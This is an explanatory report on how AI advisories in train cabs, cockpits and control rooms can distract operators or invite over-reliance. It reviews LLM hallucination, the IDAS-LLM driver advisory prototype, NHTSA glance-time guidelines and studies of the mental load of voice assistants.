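# AI Advisories in Time-Critical Cabs: Distraction, Over-Reliance and Design

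## What an AI advisory is and what the operator is already doing

An AI advisory is a message from an artificial intelligence system that suggests an action to the operator, the person controlling a vehicle, an aircraft or an industrial plant. The operator decides whether to take the suggestion and carries out any action that follows. Operators include train drivers, truck drivers, pilots and the staff who run refineries or power stations. Drivers and pilots work in a cab, which here means the place from which someone controls a moving vehicle, including a cockpit. Plant staff usually work in a control room, which is a useful comparison because they also face alarms and unfamiliar faults under time pressure.

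Machines have long advised operators, mostly about a single quantity such as speed. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can advise in full sentences on almost anything that someone has written about. A driver could ask one what a fault code means and what to do about it. But the driver has to read or hear the answer while the vehicle keeps moving, and the answer may be wrong.

### Watching, predicting, acting

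The operator watches the track, road or instruments, predicts where the vehicle and everything near it will shortly be, acts on the controls, then watches the result and repeats the cycle. On a train, the operator has to predict a long way ahead. *RailVQA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models interpret the view from a train cab, gives two reasons, which are that a train cannot leave its track to avoid something and that it needs a long distance to stop. Whoever drives it must therefore recognise fixed information such as signals and anticipate things that move, such as an animal about to cross. The paper names the sustained load on drivers' attention as one contributor to missed signals and late reactions.

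Drivers already do part of their monitoring inside the cab. Train driving in India long depended on the driver's ability to observe line-side signals and regulate speed, according to the country's Press Information Bureau. Kavach, the Indian train protection system, now shows the driver how far the train may go, the target speed and the distance to it, which the bureau calls essential above 120 km/h. An AI advisory would appear beside such a display, and the driver would have to divide attention between them.

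A cab is time-critical because the moment for an action passes whether or not the operator has decided. A train at 300 km/h covers about 83 metres every second, so the driver's last prediction gets older while they read a message. The time available varies within a single trip. A pilot may have minutes to think about a fault at cruising altitude, but only seconds for the same fault on final approach.

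Automation changes how much of the work the operator still does. *A review of artificial intelligence in train driving and control* (Xie and Yang, 2025) describes the international grades of train automation, which run from 0 to 4. At grade 1, the driver observes the track, accelerates and brakes according to the signals, and stops the train if there is a hazard. At grade 2, the system accelerates and brakes, but the driver stays in the front cab and still has to look out for hazards. From grade 3 upwards, nobody sits in the front cab. Advisories to a driver therefore concern the lower grades, where a person still has to watch the line.

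### Advisories, warnings, commands and control

A warning reports a condition, such as overspeed. A command, such as a red signal, requires the operator to do something. Automatic control takes the action itself. One piece of equipment can combine several of these. Xie and Yang describe train protection that first warns the driver with an alarm when the train overspeeds, then takes over by applying the normal brakes and then the emergency brakes.

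An advisory suggests an action but leaves the decision to the operator. The operator therefore has to check whether the suggestion is right, which takes time and some knowledge of the matter. An operator with neither may treat a confidently worded suggestion much like a command.

The familiar example on railways is the driver advisory system (DAS), which advises the driver on speed or on when to coast (shut off power and let the train roll). *高速列车辅助驾驶系统研究与开发* ("Research and development of a driving assistance system for high-speed trains") describes one such system for Chinese high-speed trains, which runs on the train's own control and management computer. It collects data about the run and calculates a target speed curve that balances safety, punctuality and energy use. The driver follows the curve by hand. Choosing when to coast and how hard to brake saves energy, within the limits that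 signalling and train protection set.

Advice of this kind is short and easy to compare with the speedometer. If it is poor, the likely result is wasted electricity or a late arrival, since the protection system still enforces the speed limit. Advice about a fault is longer and harder to check, and there may be no second system to catch a mistake.

### Language models, retrieval and hallucination

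A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that generates text from a prompt. It builds the text piece by piece, each time calculating which piece is likely to come next. It learns these likelihoods from a very large body of writing. The output is usually fluent, but it can be false or unsupported by the model's sources, which is called hallucination. Hallucinated text reads as smoothly as correct text, even when it names the wrong circuit breaker.

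The usual countermeasure is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages from manuals and gives them to the model before it answers. Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026), in *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, built a RAG system for the shipbuilder Fincantieri. Their software cuts the manuals into chunks and turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same to the operator's question, picks the chunks whose numbers are closest, and puts them in the prompt ahead of the question. The model then answers from text it could not otherwise have had, because the manuals are private.

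Retrieval helps, but it can fetch the wrong page. Troubleshooting procedures resemble one another, and Rossi and colleagues found that the right passage was often not the first result, or was missing altogether. The model could make up for some of this, but they still concluded that the system should always show its sources so that operators can check a recommendation before acting on it. Even good retrieval does not eliminate false output. In *采用知识增强大语言模型的输电线路故障处置智能辅助决策方法*, a Chinese paper on power transmission line faults, Zhou, Liu and colleagues combined matching by meaning with checks against electrical data and fault physics, and still measured hallucination in 2.9% of cases.

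### IDAS-LLM, a prototype for high-speed train drivers

The clearest attempt to bring all this into a train cab is *A Driver Advisory System Based on Large Language Model for High-Speed Train* (Luo, Xun and colleagues, 2025), which starts from an incident. A driver was accelerating towards a neutral section, a stretch of line without power that a train has to cross on its own momentum, when a warning of traction loss came up. The driver notified the onboard mechanic, who monitors the equipment and deals with faults on Chinese high-speed trains, and needed the mechanic's cooperation before deciding whether to keep accelerating. The mechanic was busy with the fault, and the driver could not get through in time to gain speed, so the train stopped in the neutral section.

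Luo and colleagues give no date, line or speed, so the incident explains why they did the work but is weak evidence of how often such things happen. It was also a failure of communication between two people, and faster contact with the mechanic might have prevented it. But it shows a gap in the advisory systems that Luo's team reviewed, which deal mainly with energy and punctuality. Even with a perfect speed curve, this driver would not have known what the fault was or whether to keep accelerating.

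The team, most of them at Beijing Jiaotong University, called their system IDAS-LLM. They started with ChatGLM3-6B, a Chinese language model with about six billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by present standards. They gathered railway laws, operating regulations and fault-handling manuals, and used a second model to turn this material into about 10,100 question-and-answer pairs. They then trained ChatGLM3-6B further on these pairs (fine-tuning), adjusting only 0.03% of its parameters. The team reported that the tuned model still hallucinated on details, so they added retrieval.

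When a fault occurs, the system produces a written suggestion for handling it on that class of train. It receives a question that gives the class of train and a diagnostic code or a description of what the driver sees. The tuned model drafts an answer from its training alone while the retrieval software searches the stored manuals for the five passages closest in meaning to the question. If the passages are close enough, the model receives them with its draft and writes a revised answer that names the document it used.

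If the passages are not close enough, the system gives the driver the first draft. This is a questionable choice for a cab, because drivers most need support with faults that the manuals do not cover or the search fails to match, and for those faults they receive an answer not based on any manual. By contrast, the power-line system that Zhou and colleagues built issues a cautious prompt or passes the case to a person when evidence is thin or contradictory.

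### What the tests measured

Luo and colleagues tested their prototype in two ways. In the first test, they rephrased 2,462 examination questions for high-speed train drivers as open questions with reference answers, then selected 300, with 100 each on law, regulations and railway expertise. They compared the system's answers with the reference answers by counting shared words. ROUGE scores measure how much of the reference answer appears in the system's answer, while BLEU scores measure how much of the system's answer appears in the reference answer. Both run from 0 to 1. The scores below are for ROUGE-1, which counts single words.

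| Question category | Original model | After fine-tuning | With retrieval added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Railway regulations | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Railway expertise | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Retrieval helped a good deal with regulations but hardly at all with railway expertise, the category that includes fault handling. The fine-tuned model's advantage over other models was also uneven. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a general model of similar size with no railway training, beat it on law (0.54) and regulations (0.47) and came within 0.01 of it on expertise. The fine-tuned model led on BLEU in all three categories. The average gain of 10% in "answer accuracy" reported in the paper's abstract matches the average rise in BLEU, from 0.05 to 0.15. A reader could easily take it to mean ten more correct answers per hundred questions, which nobody measured.

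Word overlap is a weak guide to whether advice is safe. Suppose a manual reads "keep traction off until the converter has reset". A system that answers "keep traction on until the converter has reset" matches seven of the eight words and scores 0.88 on ROUGE-1. A system that answers "do not apply power before the converter resets" is correct but scores 0.25. Luo and colleagues acknowledge the second problem, that the scores can mark a correct paraphrase as an error. The first matters more to a driver, because a single wrong word can reverse an instruction and barely change the score. The scores also give no extra weight to a missing safety step or to steps in the wrong order.

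The second test used simulated faults. The team gave the system three kinds of traction loss on one class of train, the CR400AF, then compared its advice on traction loss across train classes. They did much the same with speed and axle-temperature sensors. They report that in each case the system found the appropriate manual and summarised it into useful suggestions. This test is closer to the job than examination questions are, but it is still a demonstration, because the developers judged their own system's answers on a handful of cases and gave no error rate.

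No driver took part in either test, so the results don't show how long a driver would need to read the advice, what the driver would miss outside meanwhile, or whether the driver would notice a wrong answer. The paper also doesn't report the system's response times, although the neutral-section driver would have needed the advice while there was still time to accelerate. As a rough guide to the delay, *Intelligent Generation Method of Railway Emergency Disposal Strategy Based on Knowledge Retrieval Enhancement* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a different retrieval system, built for railway emergency response in general, took an average of 9.6 seconds to generate an emergency plan, not counting the time to read it. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (2026), a review of the wider field, says pilot studies should measure outcomes including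 unsupported statements, error detection, correction time and operator workload, none of which appear in the IDAS-LLM results.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge the two main dangers. They write that fine-tuning and retrieval reduce hallucination but cannot guarantee that every response is accurate, and that text advice may distract the driver. Their plans for future work include better railway datasets and ways to improve accuracy while still answering in real time, but do not mention distraction. No later version of IDAS-LLM or trial in a cab appears to have followed.

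Few related railway projects are meant for drivers. RailVQA, from the same university, is meant for automatic operation. Progressive Railroading's *AI's role in short line operations a prominent topic at ASLRRA event* describes LISA, an assistant that helps technicians trace faults in locomotives. *FRS for AI Based Chatbot*, from RDSO, the research organisation of Indian Railways, specifies a chatbot to guide people through the long documents that define Kavach. The European project Academics4Rail is meant for drivers, but in *Vers des outils d'aide à la conduite ferroviaire à base d'intelligence artificielle*, Merlevede, Vanderhaegen and Enjalbert (2024) describe only an aim to propose assistance for them.

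### Why anyone wants such advice, and how it can do harm

Operators still need help with faults. Rossi and colleagues observe that serious faults are rare, so even experienced operators get little practice with them. The shipbuilder in their study has more than 100 manuals, each with hundreds of procedures, many of which start from the same symptoms. Operators search these manuals with a text editor's find function. Chinese high-speed trains often run with a single driver per shift, and Luo and colleagues note that the large number of diagnostic codes places heavy demands on that driver's memory.

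*Optimization and Validation of HMI Fault Display Interface* (Xu, Yang and Li, 2026) describes cab screens on high-speed trains that fill with fault codes at power-up or when something goes wrong, hiding the critical alarm among the rest. The researchers' remedy ranks and groups the faults, shows different information to drivers, mechanics and maintenance staff, and adds a "fault dictionary" that gives each code's cause and the steps to take. They report that this cut the average time operating and maintenance staff needed to handle a fault by about 25%. The abstract does not mention a language model. Any cab assistant that writes its own sentences should be compared with a well-organised lookup table like this one, because a lookup table cannot invent a procedure.

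The railway company JR East surveyed managers, instructors and crews for its *Research on how to train crew members to respond to emergency situations* (2023) and found that crews did not understand some procedures, or the reasons behind them, well enough. A driver with such a gap has more to gain from an advisory than one who knows the procedure, but is less likely to notice when the advice is wrong and may therefore follow it. This can lead to over-reliance, which means relying on automation more than its accuracy in the situation justifies.

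Correct advice can also cause harm by distracting the operator, which means drawing their attention away from safe control of the vehicle. A correct message about a sensor can do this if it appears at a bad time, such as just before a signal.

An experiment outside the cab gives some reason to take both distraction and over-reliance seriously with language models. Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026), in *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, had 13 people search a simulated building for victims, with and without written guidance from an LLM, while a camera tracked their eyes. With the guidance, they scored more points and rescued more victims per move, although the total number rescued did not rise significantly. Their gaze also shifted towards the chat window, and novices tended to rely on the guidance passively, while experts kept scanning the scene and checking the advice against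 it.

The sample is small, and the "experts" were people who did well on tests of visual tracking and search; they did not need rescue experience. Each request for guidance also briefly revealed the victims' hidden health, so part of the benefit may have come from that information rather than the model's sentences. Participants could choose when to ask, and they were not controlling a vehicle at 83 metres a second while they read.

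## How reading a screen takes the eyes off the track or road

A driver cannot read an advisory and watch the track or road at the same time, so they read it in pieces and look up in between. Researchers have measured how people look down at car radios, touchscreens, phones and electronic maps. None of the experiments in this section involved a language model, so they are only indirect evidence about AI advice.

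### From noticing a message to finding the place again

The interruption starts before the eyes move, when something changes on the screen or a chime sounds and the driver has to decide whether to look now or finish what they are doing first. This decision is not always deliberate, since movement at the edge of vision tends to attract the eyes.

To read a screen, drivers lower their eyes and often their heads. Their eyes have to refocus from far ahead to less than a metre away, which takes longer with age. At night, their eyes also have to adjust to a bright panel after looking at a dark track or road. Only then can drivers start reading. After a second or two, they have to look up, refocus on the distance and check what has changed outside. Then they return to the screen and look for the word where they stopped.

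Finding the place is slow in a block of prose, and it can go wrong. Suppose that an assistant displays this invented advisory:

> Traction converter 2 has shut down after a cooling fault. Continue on the remaining converter. Keep traction demand below 70%, do not reset the converter while the train is moving, and tell the control centre before the next station stop.

A driver who resumes two words late, just after "do not", reads an instruction to reset the converter on the move.

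The *Guidelines for Reducing Visual-Manual Driver Distraction*, which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wrote for makers of in-car electronics, recommend that a driver be able to stop using a device and later resume at the same point or another logical one. Where feasible, the device should help, for instance by marking where the driver left off, which a chat window normally doesn't do.

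The guidelines also define a glance as the time the eyes take to reach the screen plus the time they stay there, excluding the time they take to return to the road. The driver therefore lacks a clear view of the road for slightly longer than the recorded glance.

### Why one long glance is worse than several short ones

A driver who looks down once for six seconds has their eyes off the road for as long as one who looks down three times for two seconds and checks the road in between. A car ahead is therefore equally likely to start braking while either of them is reading. But the driver who takes short glances notices after two seconds at most, and after one second on average, while the driver who takes the long glance may need six seconds and needs three on average. At 90 km/h, the car covers 75 metres in three seconds.

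The expected delay grows with the square of the glance's length, so one six-second glance adds three times as much expected delay as three two-second glances combined. The difference in danger is probably even greater, because a driver who keeps a sensible distance can absorb a delay of one second but not one of five. Paul Green, a human factors researcher, made a similar point when NHTSA consulted on the guidelines (NHTSA, 2013). He wrote that earlier research pointed to a power function with an exponent above 1, so risk would rise faster than the time spent looking away.

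Some crash data support this. The 100-Car naturalistic study recorded people driving their usual journeys on real roads. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, an industry body, told NHTSA that two later analyses of those recordings, by Liang and by Victor and Dozza, both linked the odds of a crash or near-crash to the last single glance. It called the findings on total time ambiguous. The Alliance was arguing against a stricter limit on total time, so it had a reason to read the studies this way, but the mechanism is plausible.

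Total reading time still matters indirectly, because a longer message needs more glances and any of them may be a long one. Splitting the reading into very short glances makes the driver refocus and find their place each time. If they look up too briefly between glances, they may also learn little about what has changed.

### A 40-word advisory at two speeds

The invented advisory above has 40 words. A driver reading 200 words a minute, somewhat slower than most adults read undisturbed, would need 12 seconds to read it, or six glances of two seconds each. During each glance, the vehicle covers 50 metres at 90 km/h and 167 metres at 300 km/h.

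That is the best case, because it includes no time for refocusing or finding the place. If those take half a second of each two-second glance, the driver reads only five words at a time and needs eight glances. The table compares the two cases, assuming that the driver looks up for two seconds between glances.

| | No time lost | Half a second lost per glance |
|---|---|---|
| Glances needed | 6 | 8 |
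| Total time with eyes off the track or road | 12 s | 16 s |
| Distance covered with eyes off, at 90 km/h | 300 m | 400 m |
| Distance covered with eyes off, at 300 km/h | 1,000 m | 1,333 m |
| Time from the first glance to the end of the last | 22 s | 30 s |
| Distance covered in that time, at 300 km/h | 1.8 km | 2.5 km |

These figures are calculated from assumptions, and a real driver might skim or reread a sentence. They still show that a message that looks short at a desk can occupy a high-speed train driver for more than two kilometres. With the half-second loss, only 30 words fit into 12 seconds of glances, which is one reason designers care about message length.

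### Where the limits of 2, 12 and 20 seconds come from

NHTSA recommends that drivers be able to complete a task on a built-in screen with glances of two seconds or less, while looking away from the road for no more than 12 seconds in total. The agency's test uses 24 people in a driving simulator. For 21 of them, the average glance and 85% of individual glances must last no more than two seconds, so a task can pass even if an occasional glance runs longer. In an alternative test, people see the screen for only 1.5 seconds at a time and must finish the task within 12 seconds of total viewing time.

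The 12-second limit is based on tuning a car radio by hand. NHTSA chose this task as a reference because society has long accepted that drivers do it. It tested the radios of five vehicles and used the 85th percentile, the total time that 85% of the measurements did not exceed.

The car industry had started from the same task and arrived at 20 seconds. The Alliance had no direct measurements of total time, so it combined two studies from the 1980s. The 85th percentiles were 1.9 seconds for the length of a glance in one study and 9.4 for the number of glances in the other. The Alliance rounded these to 2 and 10 and multiplied them.

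NHTSA called this a statistical error. Drivers who take long glances may well need fewer of them, and even if the length and number of glances were unrelated, only about 2% of drivers would be in the top 15% for both. The agency redid the calculation in three ways, each time multiplying an average by an 85th percentile. It got 10.3, 13.5 and 13.1 seconds, which average 12.3.

The correction is convincing, but it establishes only how long people take to tune a radio. The Alliance objected that the 85th percentile ranged from 8.1 seconds in one tested vehicle to 17.6 in another, so the result depends on which radios the agency included. Guidelines from Japan's carmakers set the total at eight seconds, and a US safety group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, asked for the same. Toyota and Ford wanted evidence of a safety benefit before the limit changed from 20 seconds to 12. NHTSA kept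 its figure on the principle that no task should distract a driver more than the radio does. So 12 seconds is a benchmark for what people tolerate, and nobody derived it from a point at which crashes become more frequent.

### Which kinds of reading to lock out

For some tasks, the agency does not rely on timing at all. It recommends that carmakers lock them out, which means disabling them while the vehicle is being driven. NHTSA lists these kinds of text:

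- books, newspapers, magazines and articles
- web pages and social media
- text-based advertising
- text messages and other correspondence
- text that scrolls automatically, at a pace the driver does not control

It would also lock out typing for messages, other communication or internet browsing. Limited amounts of other text are acceptable if the task passes the glance test. Radio World's *Radio, In-Vehicle CE Guidelines* reports that the agency had proposed a character limit but replaced it with this list. One limit under discussion, from the Japanese guidelines, was 30 characters, while the invented advisory has more than 200.

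The guidelines predate AI assistants, and it is not obvious how they would apply. The ban on displaying books, web pages and messages covers text for tasks unrelated to driving. Advice about a vehicle fault resembles the "vehicle information centers" that NHTSA treats as related to driving and subjects to the glance test. On this reading, a carmaker could display a short answer about a fault, but not a web page that the same assistant found. Many chatbots display an answer word by word as they generate it, which comes close to text that scrolls by itself.

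Slow responses can also draw a driver's eyes to the screen. The guidelines suggest that a device should respond within a quarter of a second, and clearly indicate that it is working if it needs more than two seconds. The retrieval system for railway emergencies described earlier took an average of 9.6 seconds to write a plan. A driver waiting that long may look down several times to check whether the answer has arrived, and calculations of reading time do not include those glances.

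Most professional drivers fall outside these guidelines, which are voluntary and apply only to vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), excluding heavy trucks. They also exempt ambulances, fire engines and vehicles made for law enforcement, so a police officer's built-in terminal does not have to pass the glance test. The definition of text messaging leaves out lawful uses of dispatching devices and other fleet-management equipment. NHTSA wrote that much of what it had learned about cars undoubtedly applies to other vehicles, but that more work was needed to find out whether all of it does. These exemptions are not evidence that reading while driving is safe, since a message from a dispatcher takes as long to read as one from a friend.

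### What drivers do with phones and touchscreens

Writing a message takes a driver's eyes off the road for longer than any of these limits allows. Digital Trends reported that drivers in an NHTSA study released with the guidelines looked away from the road for an average of 23.3 seconds to send a text. David Strickland, then head of the agency, said that tasks involving looking and touching could raise the risk of a crash by up to three times. The study was about texting, not AI assistants, but typing a question about a fault would be much the same task, and the driver would still have to read the answer.

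*Touchscreens in Motion* (Shen, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, examines these glances in more detail. In a driving simulator, 16 drivers with an average age of 26 followed a city route with no other traffic. As they drove, they tapped a series of targets on a tablet to the right of the steering wheel, but did not read anything. In some runs they also had to listen to numbers and repeat them, sometimes from memory.

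Without the numbers, each look away from the road lasted 1.2 seconds on average, including the time the eyes took to move to the tablet and back, but 16% of the looks lasted more than two seconds. The drivers had their eyes on the road only 43% of the time. If each glance at text had an independent 16% chance of lasting more than two seconds, a driver who needed eight glances would have about a 75% chance of at least one that long. This is the main reason total time matters even if single long glances cause the crashes.

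The tablet had a modest effect on steering. The car's average deviation from the centreline rose from 0.355 metres without the tablet to 0.406 metres with it, or by about 14% (five centimetres). The paper's abstract gives the increase as 41.9%, but that number matches the rise in the standard deviation, from 0.086 to 0.122 metres. The 14% figure is the better one to use because the standard deviation measures how much the drivers differed from one another.

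Shen and colleagues told the drivers to put safe driving first, but the road was empty, so they had little reason to look up. The study therefore shows how the tablet affected steering, but not which hazards the drivers would have missed. The drivers also took about twice as long over each tap on the tablet as a separate group who were not driving. When the drivers had to remember numbers as well, they shortened their glances to 0.9 seconds and their lane keeping did not get worse. Short glances can therefore mean that a driver is busy, and do not prove that they are driving safely.

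### How a train differs from a car

A train driver does not steer, so the drift that Shen and colleagues measured cannot happen on a train. The driver also knows from training where the signals are and can choose to read the screen between them, whereas a motorist has no such warning of a child stepping into the road.

Because a train cannot swerve and takes so long to stop, braking may no longer prevent a collision by the time the driver sees an obstacle. Young, Isaacs and colleagues point out in *Moving Map Displays* that seeing it early still matters, because the driver can sound the horn and give a person time to get off the track. Two seconds spent reading a screen may therefore leave that person two seconds less to move, even when the train could not have stopped in time anyway.

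Fixed signals are also visible for only a limited time. A signal that can be seen from 400 metres away is in view for nine seconds at 160 km/h. A two-second glance at a screen leaves plenty of time to see it, but a message that takes 30 seconds to read over several glances will overlap with the whole approach. If the cab displays signalling information, as with Kavach, the message also competes with that display for the driver's attention.

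Rail researchers have borrowed the two-second threshold from cars. It is a convenient way to count long looks. But car and train drivers can do different things with the time they save by looking up sooner, so a train driver's safe limit could be longer or shorter than two seconds, and it could vary along the line.

### Chatsworth and the moving map

In the best-known rail accident of this kind, a commuter train failed to stop at a red signal in Chatsworth, California, in 2008 and collided with a freight train. According to Young and colleagues, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been texting while driving the train.

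The accident shows that a driver attending to a screen can miss a fixed signal in a known place. It is weaker evidence about advisories, because private texting has nothing to do with the train and involves writing as well as reading. One collision also cannot show how often a short fault message would have the same result.

A US law of the same year required railways to install positive train control, which can brake a train automatically before it passes a red signal. Its cab equipment included a new electronic map that moves with the train and shows the signals, gradients and speed restrictions ahead. Some people in the industry worried that drivers would spend too much time looking at the map. In an earlier pilot study, seven people with no training as train drivers spent less time over the speed limit when they had the moving map as well as a paper chart.

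Young and colleagues then tested 16 licensed train drivers in a full-sized locomotive simulator. Half used a moving map on a tablet and half used a paper map. None knew the route. Each drove 39 miles into Chicago twice, and each run included ten events that called for a particular response, such as a trespasser, a vehicle on the track, or a signal that changed from green to red. A rail safety expert marked each response as correct or incorrect, and the team also tracked where the drivers looked.

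| | Moving map | Paper map |
|---|---|---|
| Events handled correctly | 80.8% | 75.9% |
| Same, leaving out zones where drivers must not use the horn | 77.5% | 73.7% |
| Time spent looking out of the front window | about 42% | about 52% |
| Glances inside the cab that lasted over two seconds | 25.8% | 27.5% |
| Share of the run spent in long looks inside the cab | 11.2% | 14.5% |

The drivers with the moving map handled slightly more events correctly, but the type of map had no statistically significant effect once the no-horn zones were left out (p = 0.412). A difference this large could easily arise by chance with eight drivers in each group. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the improvement as significant.

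The results for glances are harder to interpret because the paper's abstract and results section are inconsistent. The abstract reports that drivers made over 61% more long glances inside the cab with the moving map, but this figure comes from two of the 16 drivers. The results section covers 12 drivers and shows a slight difference in the opposite direction, as the table shows. Slides by Young, in *Moving Map Displays*, give 142 long glances for each type of map, out of 550 glances with the moving map and 517 with the paper one. The final project report by Fisher and Romoser (2015), in *Moving Map Displays*, repeats the figures from the results section and omits the 61%. Citing the study as proof that moving maps keep drivers looking down means relying on the 61% figure, which is its weakest.

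The study does not rule out distraction from the moving map either. Drivers who had it spent less of the run looking out of the front window, although they looked at the tablet for under 4% of the time. They must have spent most of the difference looking elsewhere, and the paper does not explain why. Perhaps the more useful finding is that, in both groups, about a quarter of glances inside the cab lasted more than two seconds, the limit for cars, even when drivers had only a paper map and the usual gauges. An advisory would add to the time drivers already spend looking inside the cab.

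### Two levels of advice on Dutch trains

The most favourable result comes from Netherlands Railways, which gives its drivers an advisory system on a tablet. According to *Analysis of energy-efficient train driving applications in real-world operations*, the tablet advises drivers when to coast and shows the route, the timetable, temporary speed restrictions and the sections of line occupied by trains ahead.

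In *Assessing the impact of driver advisory systems on train driver workload*, Verstappen, Pikaar and Zon (2022) tested two levels of advisory system in a simulator. One gave drivers information about the route, and the other gave advice on coasting. The drivers also used an ordinary static timetable for comparison. The researchers tracked the drivers' eyes, asked them to rate their mental effort and recorded how safely they drove.

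Neither level reduced safety or drew attention away from the trackside. Drivers were significantly safer with the route information than with the timetable alone. Verstappen and colleagues also found that the systems could reduce workload when their functions suited the situation, but warned that a driver with too little to do may perform worse.

So an additional screen does not necessarily make a train driver less safe. Some information helps drivers anticipate what is coming, and showing it on a screen may save them from searching for it elsewhere. The effect also depends on what drivers would do without the screen. The Dutch drivers had a timetable to read without the system, and the American drivers had a paper map. A 40-word answer about an unfamiliar fault code could take a driver's eyes off the line for less time than searching a manual, but it adds reading if the driver would otherwise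 have called a mechanic by radio.

The Dutch result applies to older automation with a small, familiar set of messages. A driver can learn where the coasting advice appears and take it in at a glance, but an LLM may phrase each answer differently and put the important word anywhere in it. Rad, Lefsrud and colleagues reviewed 46 publications in *Literature review on cognitive impacts of cab warning systems* and cite an earlier, less reassuring Dutch study, also led by Verstappen. That 2017 study found that using communication and information devices could conflict with driving. The conflict was greatest in critical situations, when a driver is most likely to ask for advice about a fault.

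## How listening and talking to an assistant load the mind

A driver can listen to an advisory while watching the track or road, so speech avoids much of the visual distraction of reading. *Assessing the visual and cognitive demands of in-vehicle information systems* cites a test of two 2013 cars in which drivers glanced away from the road less often and for less time with voice control than with screens and buttons. But they rated the workload of voice control higher. Listening, understanding and answering create cognitive load, the demand a task places on attention and working memory (the small amount a person can hold in mind at once). A driver under this load can look straight at a signal and fail to notice it.

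### Why listening competes with watching

Multiple resource theory is a common account of why some tasks combine better than others. It treats attention as several partly separate supplies. Wickens, in *Multiple resources and mental workload*, sorts them along four dimensions:

- the stage of the task, where perceiving and thinking use different resources from carrying out a response
- the kind of material, which is either spatial or verbal
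- the sense, which is either sight or hearing
- the kind of vision, where focal vision picks out details such as words, and ambient vision registers movement and position

Driving is mostly visual and spatial, and the driver responds with hands and feet. Conversation is auditory and verbal, with spoken responses. The theory therefore predicts that talking will interfere with driving less than reading does, but will still interfere somewhat because both tasks need perception and thought. Wickens's article draws on an earlier mathematical theory in which interference depends on how hard each task is, how much the two need the same resources, and how the person divides effort between them. A difficult conversation can therefore impair driving even though it doesn't use the eyes. If an assistant speaks while a controller is on the radio, both messages need the driver's hearing and verbal processing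 at the same time.

The theory is less helpful for predicting which task a person will neglect. A driver who doesn't listen to speech as it is spoken will miss it, so the driver has a reason to listen now and look properly later.

Some mental work also seems to happen one piece at a time, whichever senses it involves. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, describes a "stubborn bottleneck" in choosing actions and probably in retrieving memories. While someone is choosing one response, the next choice has to wait. In simulated driving, people brake later if they have to make another simple decision just before the brake lights of the car ahead come on, even when that decision is about a sound. Each wait lasts only a fraction of a second, but a conversation requires many small decisions about what to say.

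### Measuring load with a signal and a switch

Researchers cannot observe cognitive load directly, so they give drivers a small extra task and measure how well the drivers do it. In the detection response task (DRT), a signal comes every three to five seconds and the driver responds by pressing a switch worn on a finger. A press counts as a hit if it comes between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds after the signal (Stojmenova and Sodnik, 2018, *Detection-Response Task*). Researchers run the test with and without the activity they are studying. More misses or slower presses during the activity mean it takes up attention.

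The signal can be a light, a tone or a vibration. A driver may miss a dashboard light simply because they were checking a mirror, so some researchers mount the light on a headband or fix a small buzzer to the collarbone. The test also disturbs driving a little. In an experiment by Stojmenova and Sodnik, drivers kept a less steady speed when they had to respond to lights or vibrations.

This test is more useful for comparing activities than for predicting accidents. The buzz has no meaning for the drive, and a sensible driver may ignore it when the road gets busy, so a driver who misses 40% of buzzes would not miss 40% of red signals.

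### What older voice systems cost

Before language models, drivers had to speak to their cars in fixed commands. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2016), in *Talking to your car can drive you to distraction*, had 257 people call contacts, dial numbers and tune the radio by voice in ten car models. On their scale of mental load, 1 was driving alone and 5 was driving while judging whether sums were correct and remembering words. The voice systems averaged 3.34, and individual cars ranged from 2.37 to 4.57.

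Earlier work by the same group put phone conversations at about 2 on this scale. A simulated dictation system that never misheard scored 3, and Apple's Siri exceeded 4. The researchers attribute Siri's higher score mainly to its errors, since it could require exact wording and make the driver start again. Language models handle loose phrasing far better, so they should have reduced this part of the load. A more natural voice would probably not help, because the group found no systematic difference between human and synthetic speech.

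After five days of practice, drivers responded to the signals 9% faster during voice tasks than on the first day, but tasks that were hard at first remained relatively hard.

Drivers also responded more slowly than in undistracted driving for up to 27 seconds after a voice task ended. On the curve that Strayer and colleagues fitted, the average response time fell from about 0.81 seconds just after the task to 0.53 seconds by the end of that period. A train at 160 km/h covers 1.2 km in 27 seconds. If LLM advice has a similar after-effect, a train driver who stops talking just before a signal comes into view may not be fully attentive when it appears.

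### Gemini Live on public roads

In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini Live, Google's spoken AI assistant, around Bowie, Maryland. They recruited 32 drivers to get a balanced group of 24, with three women and three men in each of four age bands from 18 to 60. They excluded six people for reasons such as driving ability, equipment failure or leaving early, and do not account for the other two. All participants already used a voice assistant at least three times a week.

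The route took about 72 minutes. It avoided highways, had few stops and had speed limits of at most 45 mph (72 km/h). Drivers wore a DRT buzzer on the collarbone and glasses that tracked their eyes. They did five tasks:

- following a map on the car's screen, with spoken directions switched off, for five minutes
- talking to an experimenter on a hands-free call for about 90 seconds
- asking Gemini Live one question and hearing the answer, which took 35 seconds on average
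- holding a longer conversation with Gemini Live, which averaged just over two minutes
- doing the same kind of memory task that Strayer's group used

The map stayed on the screen during the other four tasks.

| Task | DRT signals missed | Average glance at the screen | Total time looking at the screen | Average time between those glances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | 28.7% | 0.58 s | 16.5 s | 10.8 s |
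| Hands-free call | 43.1% | 0.60 s | 13.2 s | 9.8 s |
| Short AI exchange | 44.5% | 0.70 s | 5.6 s | 3.9 s |
| Longer AI conversation | 43.0% | 0.63 s | 10.1 s | 7.4 s |
| Memory task | 52.3% | 0.48 s | 13.3 s | 19.1 s |

Talking raised the miss rate by at least half, whether drivers talked to a person or to Gemini Live. All three kinds of conversation fell 60% to 67% of the way from the map to the memory task. The paper concludes that both kinds of AI conversation were less demanding than the memory task, but the difference was not statistically significant for the short exchange.

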